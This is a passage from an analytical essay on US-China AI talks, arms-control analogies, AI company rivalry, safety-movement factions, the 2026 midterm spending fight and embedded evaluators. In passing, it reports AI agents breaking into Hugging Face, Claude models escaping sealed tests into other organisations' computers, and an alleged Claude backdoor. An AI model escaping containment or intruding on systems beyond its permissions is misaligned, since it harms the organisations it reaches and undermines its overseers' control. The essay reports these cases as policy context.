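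Reagan's hostility toward the Soviet Union may have helped him win support for the INF Treaty at home. Few people could accuse him of being soft on communism after his "evil empire" speech, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Inspections ended in 2001, but the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

### The treaty without inspectors

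In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 the two countries and many others signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

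The Soviet government soon expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited it.

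The Americans who distrusted the Soviet Union were therefore right about a matter where a mistake could have killed huge numbers of people. But their distrust was no guide to which accusations were true. In 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons that fell on villages in Southeast Asia as "yellow rain". Scientists who examined the samples concluded that they were mostly bee droppings, though the government never withdrew the charge.

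Soviet scientists also had a hostile story about the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed that the Americans were secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention too. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. His account is convenient for him because it makes his work sound defensive. If it is accurate, inspections might have reassured the Soviets as well as exposed their cheating. But generals who wanted the weapons anyway might have ignored the findings.

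The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors in 1972, so the practical choice was a treaty without verification or no treaty. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it thought biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, and so expected to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated. A country that gave up a lead in AI for an agreement it couldn't check might lose much more.

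Inspections for biological weapons would have been difficult, since a plant that makes vaccines can make weapons with much of the same equipment. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. AI has a similar problem, because developers can use the same chips to train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

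### From missiles to AI models

In these cases, rivals could infer very little about what a government was building from how bad that government was. Nazi Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles in 1961 and an enormous biological weapons programme in the 1980s. Hostile images of their rivals probably made American leaders quicker to believe in a race and slower to accept that there wasn't one. The evidence that such images block agreements is weaker. Kennedy and Reagan both signed treaties with the Soviet Union while condemning its system, and both treaties covered things that each side could check.

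Six cases can't establish much, and these six aren't independent. The United States took part in all of them, and its negotiators in the 1980s knew what had gone wrong in earlier agreements. The cases are also famous and were chosen by people who know how they ended. In 1963 American officials were so worried about a Chinese atomic bomb that they discussed attacking China's nuclear sites. China tested its first bomb the next year and the United States tolerated it, but writers on arms races mention this case much less often than these six. Including more such cases might make hostile talk look less important.

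Nuclear weapons also differ from AI. A missile silo shows up in a satellite photograph, whereas a company can copy an AI model onto another computer without anyone outside noticing. Zaidi and Dafoe list verification as one reason nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI. Another is that private companies are developing AI, while governments controlled the bomb. They also point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but that AI has no obvious point at which a country has enough.

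In *Beyond the Space Race*, the former American diplomat Max Scott notes that the United States and the Soviet Union could both see when one of them had reached orbit or landed on the Moon, whereas progress in AI is continuous and has no agreed end. The two countries also signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, so they didn't need to settle who had won before agreeing on rules. For AI, the closest equivalent to a countable missile is probably the large data centre, which is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the buildings and perhaps the chips inside, but they would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

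## AI talks between the United States and China

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and promised to work together to understand the risks.

The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China two weeks earlier, but China still signed the declaration. Signing was easy because the declaration didn't commit governments to any specific action, which also meant there was nothing to verify.

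According to Fudan University, the direct talks go back to a meeting in San Francisco later that month, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

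Conflicting interests explain the Geneva talks better than hostile framing does. China wanted chips that the United States didn't want it to have, and the two sides would have disagreed about this even if their delegations had been more polite. They could still agree on broad principles. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations that spring, and in July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use the technology.

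In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Relations were bad at the time, and China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. Neither country could check that the other was keeping its word, because states guard their launch procedures closely.

The lack of verification mattered little in this case because each country had its own reasons to keep its promise. A leader who lets software start a nuclear war has lost control of his own weapons, whatever his rival does. In the model of a pause between states, this case falls in the range where each side holds back regardless of what the other does, so neither needs trust or inspectors. A promise to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to make without trust or inspectors.

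### The two-year gap

More than two years passed before the next official talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, calls the gap "remarkable" given how fast the technology was moving.

Donald Trump's rhetoric about winning a race can't explain the whole gap in the talks, because about eight months of the gap fell under Biden, whose government had started the dialogue. The change of president and the 2025 trade war probably explain more. Trump and Xi also agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks while Trump was still saying that whichever country leads in AI "wins". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that China announced the new dialogue before the White House did.

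The change was probably in the technology. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes both governments' worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse increasingly powerful models.

People in each country then argued that the talks would give their own side an advantage. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) said talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it was afraid of losing. This looks a little like reactive devaluation, where an offer of talks is taken as a sign of weakness because a rival made it. Beijing still accepted, and telling the public that the other side was frightened may even have made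 accepting easier.

### Accusations in September 2026

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. A developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to respond similarly, which can cost far less than discovering the methods independently. Companies often do this with their own models, but the leading American developers forbid competitors from doing it with theirs.

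On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew what the firms were doing. China called the accusation "groundless". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China has also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

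Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the six firms, because records of suspicious accounts can show who sent a model millions of questions but not what they did with the answers. But the dispute has a real commercial basis. If a company can copy much of a rival's work by asking the rival's model questions, a lead that cost billions of dollars may last only a few months. American developers would object to that even if they admired the Chinese government.

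The Chinese side was suspicious too. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, argued more generally against an agreement, claiming that the United States could neither trust China nor check what it was doing. If both claims are true, an agreement to slow down would leave the United States in a prisoner's dilemma with no way to detect cheating. But the Lima statement needed neither trust nor checking, so his argument applies only to agreements in which a country gives up something it would otherwise want.

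Amodei's essay of 12 September tested Falcucci's warning that calling a Chinese lead a "grave danger" would discourage Beijing from negotiating. Two days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Falcucci was therefore right that the phrase would cause offence, although Chinese officials could also have been objecting to Amodei's recommendation to keep the chip restrictions.

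The day after the ministry's statement, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had such a dialogue.

### An agreement with two names

Bessent made his announcement in New York after meeting He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Diplomats had handled the Geneva talks. Trade negotiators meet regularly and have authority to make deals, but putting them in charge of AI talks also makes it easier for either side to withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on tariffs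 or semiconductors.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among eight outcomes. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Neither government explained what would count as an incident or how quickly it would have to report one.

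The two governments used different names for the dialogue. Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence". The White House therefore announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, and claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term. China's list has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term, which doesn't mean that China adopted it. Trump also said that Xi seemed to like the new name, and China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

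The difference has little to do with hostility, and both governments were polite about it, but it could still cause trouble later. An official might reasonably wonder whether a fault in a model well short of superintelligence, in the usual sense, is a "super intelligence incident" that they need to report.

### What each government is afraid of

American officials mostly fear what other people might do with AI. According to Xiao, the two documents on AI security that the Trump administration issued in June 2026 cover cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them against computer systems. In this view, a more capable Chinese model is part of the danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

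Chinese leaders talk more than American leaders about keeping AI under control. In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should set up early warning and emergency response systems and "ensure that AI is always under human control". This doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing worries more than Washington about AI escaping human control, because a one-party state could also use the phrase to mean that the party should control what AI tells its citizens.

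China also fears being kept behind. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in their competition over AI. Beijing objects to any safety measure that could stop it from catching up. Chip restrictions show why this is hard to settle. American officials consider a shortage of chips in China a gain for safety, but it is the very harm Chinese officials want the talks to remove. The two positions would be incompatible even if neither side thought the other was evil, and kinder language wouldn't change that.

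Chinese and American concerns about AI do have some overlap, though. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework is now in version 3.0. The second version, published in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles and warned that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American developers test their models for the same dangers. The framework is guidance, not law, so it is better evidence of what Chinese officials worry about than of what Chinese companies do.

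An accident in July 2026 gave both governments a reason to care about each other's failures. About 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. If so, Chinese software helped stop an accident that began in the United States, without any agreement between the two governments.

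### Cooperation for rivals who stay rivals

The incident channel is for countries that expect to keep distrusting each other. If an AI system malfunctioned and damaged a foreign power grid, the affected government would have little time to decide whether it was under attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that an alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only that they recognise a shared weakness.

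He is right up to a point, as a hypothetical example shows. An AI system on Chinese computers damages part of the American grid, and American officials think there is a 50% chance that China did it deliberately. If it was an accident, there is an 80% chance that China will send an alert saying so. If it was deliberate, China might lie by sending the same alert.

| Chance of a false alert after a deliberate attack | Chance that it was deliberate, after an alert | Chance that it was deliberate, after silence |
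|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% | 75% |
| 10% | 11% | 82% |

In the first row the alert is worthless, because a dishonest government would be as likely to send it as an honest one. In the last row it is very reassuring, even to officials who think China lies whenever it can. The two countries could move towards the last row by agreeing in advance on hard-to-fake technical records that must accompany any alert.

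Once officials expect an alert after an accident, they will take silence as a sign of guilt, so a channel that nobody answers could be worse than no channel. Calls between the two countries have gone unanswered before. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

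Companies would also usually learn of an AI accident before their governments did, but the proposed system doesn't yet include them. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building from there.

Scientists have gone further than officials. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. These researchers were already willing to meet, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the two governments would accept. But it does suggest that the technical side of an agreement is not the main obstacle, which is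 also Xiao's view.

Sharing safety research can help a rival in the wrong way. In 2025 Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They asked whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They considered four areas of research, and the risks differ a good deal between them:

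- **Verification:** Methods of checking what a developer has done needn't make anyone's models more capable. The main risk is that a country that helps to design an inspection system also learns where it is weak.
- **Protocols:** Agreed procedures for testing models or reporting accidents give away little about how a model works, as long as countries share the procedure and not the results.
- **Infrastructure:** Shared software or computing facilities could give a rival somewhere to plant a flaw or look for secrets.
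- **Evaluations:** A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information, and the results could show a rival what a country's best models can do.

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols may be suitable for cooperation. I expect the two governments to find protocols easier, since they could agree on a reporting procedure without letting anyone into a data centre.

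 They could not do that with verification, which is the half of Sacks's objection that matters most.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals for verification start with those. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each advanced chip.
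2. Each chip occasionally records a kind of fingerprint of the model it is working on.
3. Developers keep records of how they trained their models.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training, to see whether the fingerprints match the records.

Sampling could be quite effective. If a developer used 2% of the registered chips for forbidden training, inspectors who checked 150 registered chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been used this way. They would have no chance of finding smuggled chips that weren't on the register. Distillation would also be hard to catch, because the questions sent to the model look much like ordinary use.

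Nobody has built such a system on the scale a treaty would need, and distrust makes it harder to build one. In July 2025, while American lawmakers were proposing that exported chips report their location, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. The suspicion had some basis, because a feature that lets Americans check on a chip may also let them spy through it or switch it off.

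Sacks is therefore right that the United States couldn't currently check a Chinese promise to limit AI training, but his argument doesn't show that it never could. Until somebody finds a way to check such promises, neither government can see what the other is doing, which is when hostile labels are likely to matter most.

### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

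In September, Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a round of talks. But on 16 November the American Commerce Department issued rules that made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes how Xi had greeted Trump at the airport with a hug and Trump called him a friend. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) follows, Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI.

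The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. However, the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent didn't define "major", and an officer who takes two seconds to approve a computer's recommendation could arguably count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

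Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November or whether the incident channel is working yet.

Hostile language doesn't rule out talks. The two governments held their first AI session in over two years within two weeks of the distillation accusations, and their presidents met again three days after the new chip rules. It is harder to tell whether hostile language limits what the talks achieve, because there is no way to know what would have happened in September if government agencies had been more polite. The friendliness in Shenzhen is a partial test, and it produced a spoken promise about weapons but no relief on chips. That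 fits the view that interests and verification are the bigger obstacles, but friendliness between the presidents may have little effect while their departments still call the other country malicious or a monopolist.

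## Rivalry among AI companies and camps in the AI debate

The argument that the better side must develop the technology first also helped to create several American AI companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory at the time. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public after Musk sued the company.

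Some of the founders feared particular people, though Altman's email didn't call Google wicked. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to stop Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, from creating an "AGI dictatorship". Within two years, Musk's co-founders had the same fear about him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

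Google also influenced how much money OpenAI thought it needed. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk objected to a plan to raise $100 million because it would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and suggested announcing $1 billion. In OpenAI's account, which The Daily Dot quotes, Musk left saying that there had to be "a relevant competitor to Google/DeepMind". OpenAI published that account to defend itself against his lawsuit, so it had reason to choose favorable details. Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023.

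By then, seven senior OpenAI employees had also left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Justen writes that they reportedly didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. So people who agreed that a more trustworthy group should lead AI development kept disagreeing about which group that was, and they founded another company each time.

### Whether a careful company makes the others careful

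More competitors should make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong's model with no information, *μ* at 0.5 and enmity at 0.5, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. Enmity among all three would have to fall to about 0.33 to bring the risk back to 50%. People who start a company because they distrust the leader are unlikely to reduce enmity.

At least once, a new competitor seems to have sped up a rival's release. Google had built a chatbot by 2021 but mostly kept it from the public. It released a chatbot about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

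Anthropic replies that a careful company can push its competitors to be more careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI carefully and still make money, and the others have to compete with it on safety. In the fuller version of the argument that Justen describes, only a company with the most capable models can do some of the safety research those models need, put pressure on competitors to match its commitments, and warn governments when it sees signs of danger. Critics close to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, think Anthropic is hypocritical for building the technology it warns about.

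Some people who find the "careful competitor" argument convincing have invested in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was a major early investor, though he reportedly moved his stake to a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient Giving funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses.

The argument has some support. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But the British government was asking companies for such policies that autumn, so the two companies had another reason to write them. A company can also weaken a policy it wrote for itself.

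Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has also argued that Anthropic's practices spread to its rivals through recruiting. This could work if good researchers prefer careful employers, because other companies would then have to become more careful in order to hire them. But good researchers also build more capable models, so the company that attracts them may speed up the race. The extra competition is easier to document than the higher standards.

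### Camps that work on the same problem

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause attracted more than 30,000 signatures. It also drew angry criticism from other researchers trying to reduce the harm AI does. They thought it shifted attention from harm companies were already causing to speculative dangers.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes behind this quarrel. The stereotypical AI ethics researcher cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, thinks the causes are social, and dismisses recent progress as hype. The stereotypical alignment researcher cares about human extinction, thinks the problem is technical, and believes the hype. Each camp also has a low opinion of the other's character. Some ethics researchers have traced alignment's ideas to eugenics, while some alignment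 researchers have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues".

Bristow and colleagues also find real differences between alignment and ethics researchers, mainly over how likely AI is to escape human control. Alignment researchers generally expect this to become possible, while ethics researchers consider it very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers also tend to want the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. But both groups want regulation, think companies neglect their responsibilities, and blame competitive pressure for some of the harm.

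The disagreement about control is partly about predictions, so events can change it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it became harder to dismiss as fantasy the idea that AI systems could act against their developers' wishes. The break-in didn't show that AI systems could cause human extinction, and it had no bearing on whose interests should come first.

Another camp, effective accelerationism (e/acc), wants to speed AI up. It began on Twitter in late 2022, and its founder claimed that humanity should follow the "will of the universe" towards greater intelligence. Justen lists more practical concerns among its supporters, who worry that safety rules could give governments too much power, protect big companies from small ones, and delay cures that would save lives. People in this debate often call those who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers", which makes it easy to ignore what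 they are asking for.

People also change camps. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans and transforms the world, "as fast as possible". In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. In 2023 he called for an end to the development of advanced AI.

### Tegmark's line through the safety community

Even people who agree that AI could cause human extinction have divided into camps. Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* contrasts those who want to race to superintelligence safely with those who don't want to race at all. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, but when Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, none did.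 He thinks people willing to race tend to prefer voluntary commitments, while those who oppose racing want binding standards like those for new medicines.

One employee of a leading company told Tegmark he would have signed if not for the effect on his career. Tegmark suggested that such people send him a promise to sign if, say, five or ten of their colleagues did. This is a neat solution to an assurance game, because nobody who makes the promise risks being the only one to sign.

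Some readers objected to his dividing line. One thought the title encouraged polarisation and that naming the groups could make them more real. Another, who leaned towards racing safely, complained that opponents of racing never explained how a treaty would work while Russia was at war and China was threatening Taiwan. Someone else answered that the old alliance had hidden a disagreement about whether to do something that could kill everyone, and that exposing this disagreement was better.

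When a reader suggested a group that supports both safety research and efforts to stop the race, another called this group "fake", believing that most people who claimed to hold the middle position were really helping the race. That might be true of some of them, but the exchange shows how quickly a division into two sides can make people in between look dishonest. In *Are you here to win or the win the race?*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum admits to having less trust in people who want to beat China and to doubting whether to cooperate with them. The writer also worries about a rift and doesn't know how to prevent one.

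Some people also don't fit neatly on either side of Tegmark's line. Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause and a deal with China. If China refuses, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way around such divisions, using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement." Judges who disagree about moral philosophy can still agree on how to decide a case. Stix and Maas thought that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about future ones could similarly support some of the same AI policies for their own reasons.

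A law requiring outsiders to test models before release is a good candidate for cooperation between the camps. Without having to convert one another, an ethics researcher might support it to catch discrimination, an alignment researcher to catch deception, and a general to catch help with biological weapons. Something similar happened in July 2025, when Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium on state AI laws alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

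Groups that support the same position for different reasons can block a law more easily than they can write one. Opponents of the moratorium only had to agree to vote no, but supporters of a testing law have to decide what inspectors test for and who pays. If the money covers only one kind of test, the ethics and alignment researchers will have to argue about their reasons. An agreement without shared reasons may also end when new evidence makes one group lose interest.

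### The fight over the 2026 elections

Two political funding networks brought the quarrel over regulation into the elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had launched, wanted light federal rules. Public First, with money from Anthropic and Amodei, wanted stricter ones. These are the figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which came out when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

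| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate looks better than it was, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws.

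The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the campaign against him mobilised people who wanted stricter rules. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI funds changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

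Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost despite spending by Leading the Future and its allies. NDTV Profit puts that spending at more than $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes $4.8 million to a closely linked fund. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI funds lost. However, Democrats did well across the country, so many of those candidates might have lost regardless of their views on AI.

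Political spending didn't always win a candidate's agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Although the two networks wanted different laws, both promoted AI and got most of their money from the technology industry. Many voters were suspicious of the whole industry. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had pointed out in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that both progressives and Trump supporters were fighting data centres in their towns. Some Democrats told a good-versus-bad story with American billionaires as the bad side. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own product could end humanity.

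Hostility towards the AI industry increased support for regulating it, which doesn't fit easily with the claim that good-versus-bad stories make safety harder. But anger may not produce the most helpful rules. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which does little to make anyone test a model more carefully. Leading the Future's spokesman noted that a federal AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a well-funded minority can still block one.

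### Competitors who asked to slow down

In late July 2026, while their companies' leaders were paying for opposing campaigns, 1,324 employees of several AI companies signed the same letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (described in Internet Governance Project, 2026). The letter warned that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but it didn't commit any company to using them.

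On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* set out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
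3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they can, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Altman agreed that companies needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's delay of its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was defending each company's right to decide when to take precautions.

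Accidents probably explain much of the timing. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic couldn't treat such incidents as only its rival's problem, because its own Claude models had escaped from sealed tests and got into other organisations' computers.

Public alarm was growing too, especially after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about AI. Commercial interest may also have helped. Alberto notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of other companies, and companies in front lose less from a joint slowdown. Some people saw Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. These pressures all came within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

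Kinder language explains less of the cooperation than the accidents do. Amodei still called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger, and the rival political networks kept fighting until November. Altman's friendly reply may have made coordination easier, but it came after the accidents.

### What the evaluators were allowed to see

The pledge about evaluators is the easiest to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also chose the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators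 shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced its programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but the access is narrower than Altman promised:

- **Time:** Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks.
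- **Employees:** If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx.
- **Publication:** Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

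Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, carried by Boise State Public Radio). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge.

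This partly supports Amodei's idea of a "race to the top". Altman publicly matched Anthropic's promise, and OpenAI then admitted outsiders, though on weaker terms. OpenAI was also under other pressures. It linked the programme to the White House accord it had signed in September, and California sued the company over loss of control of its agents the same week, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

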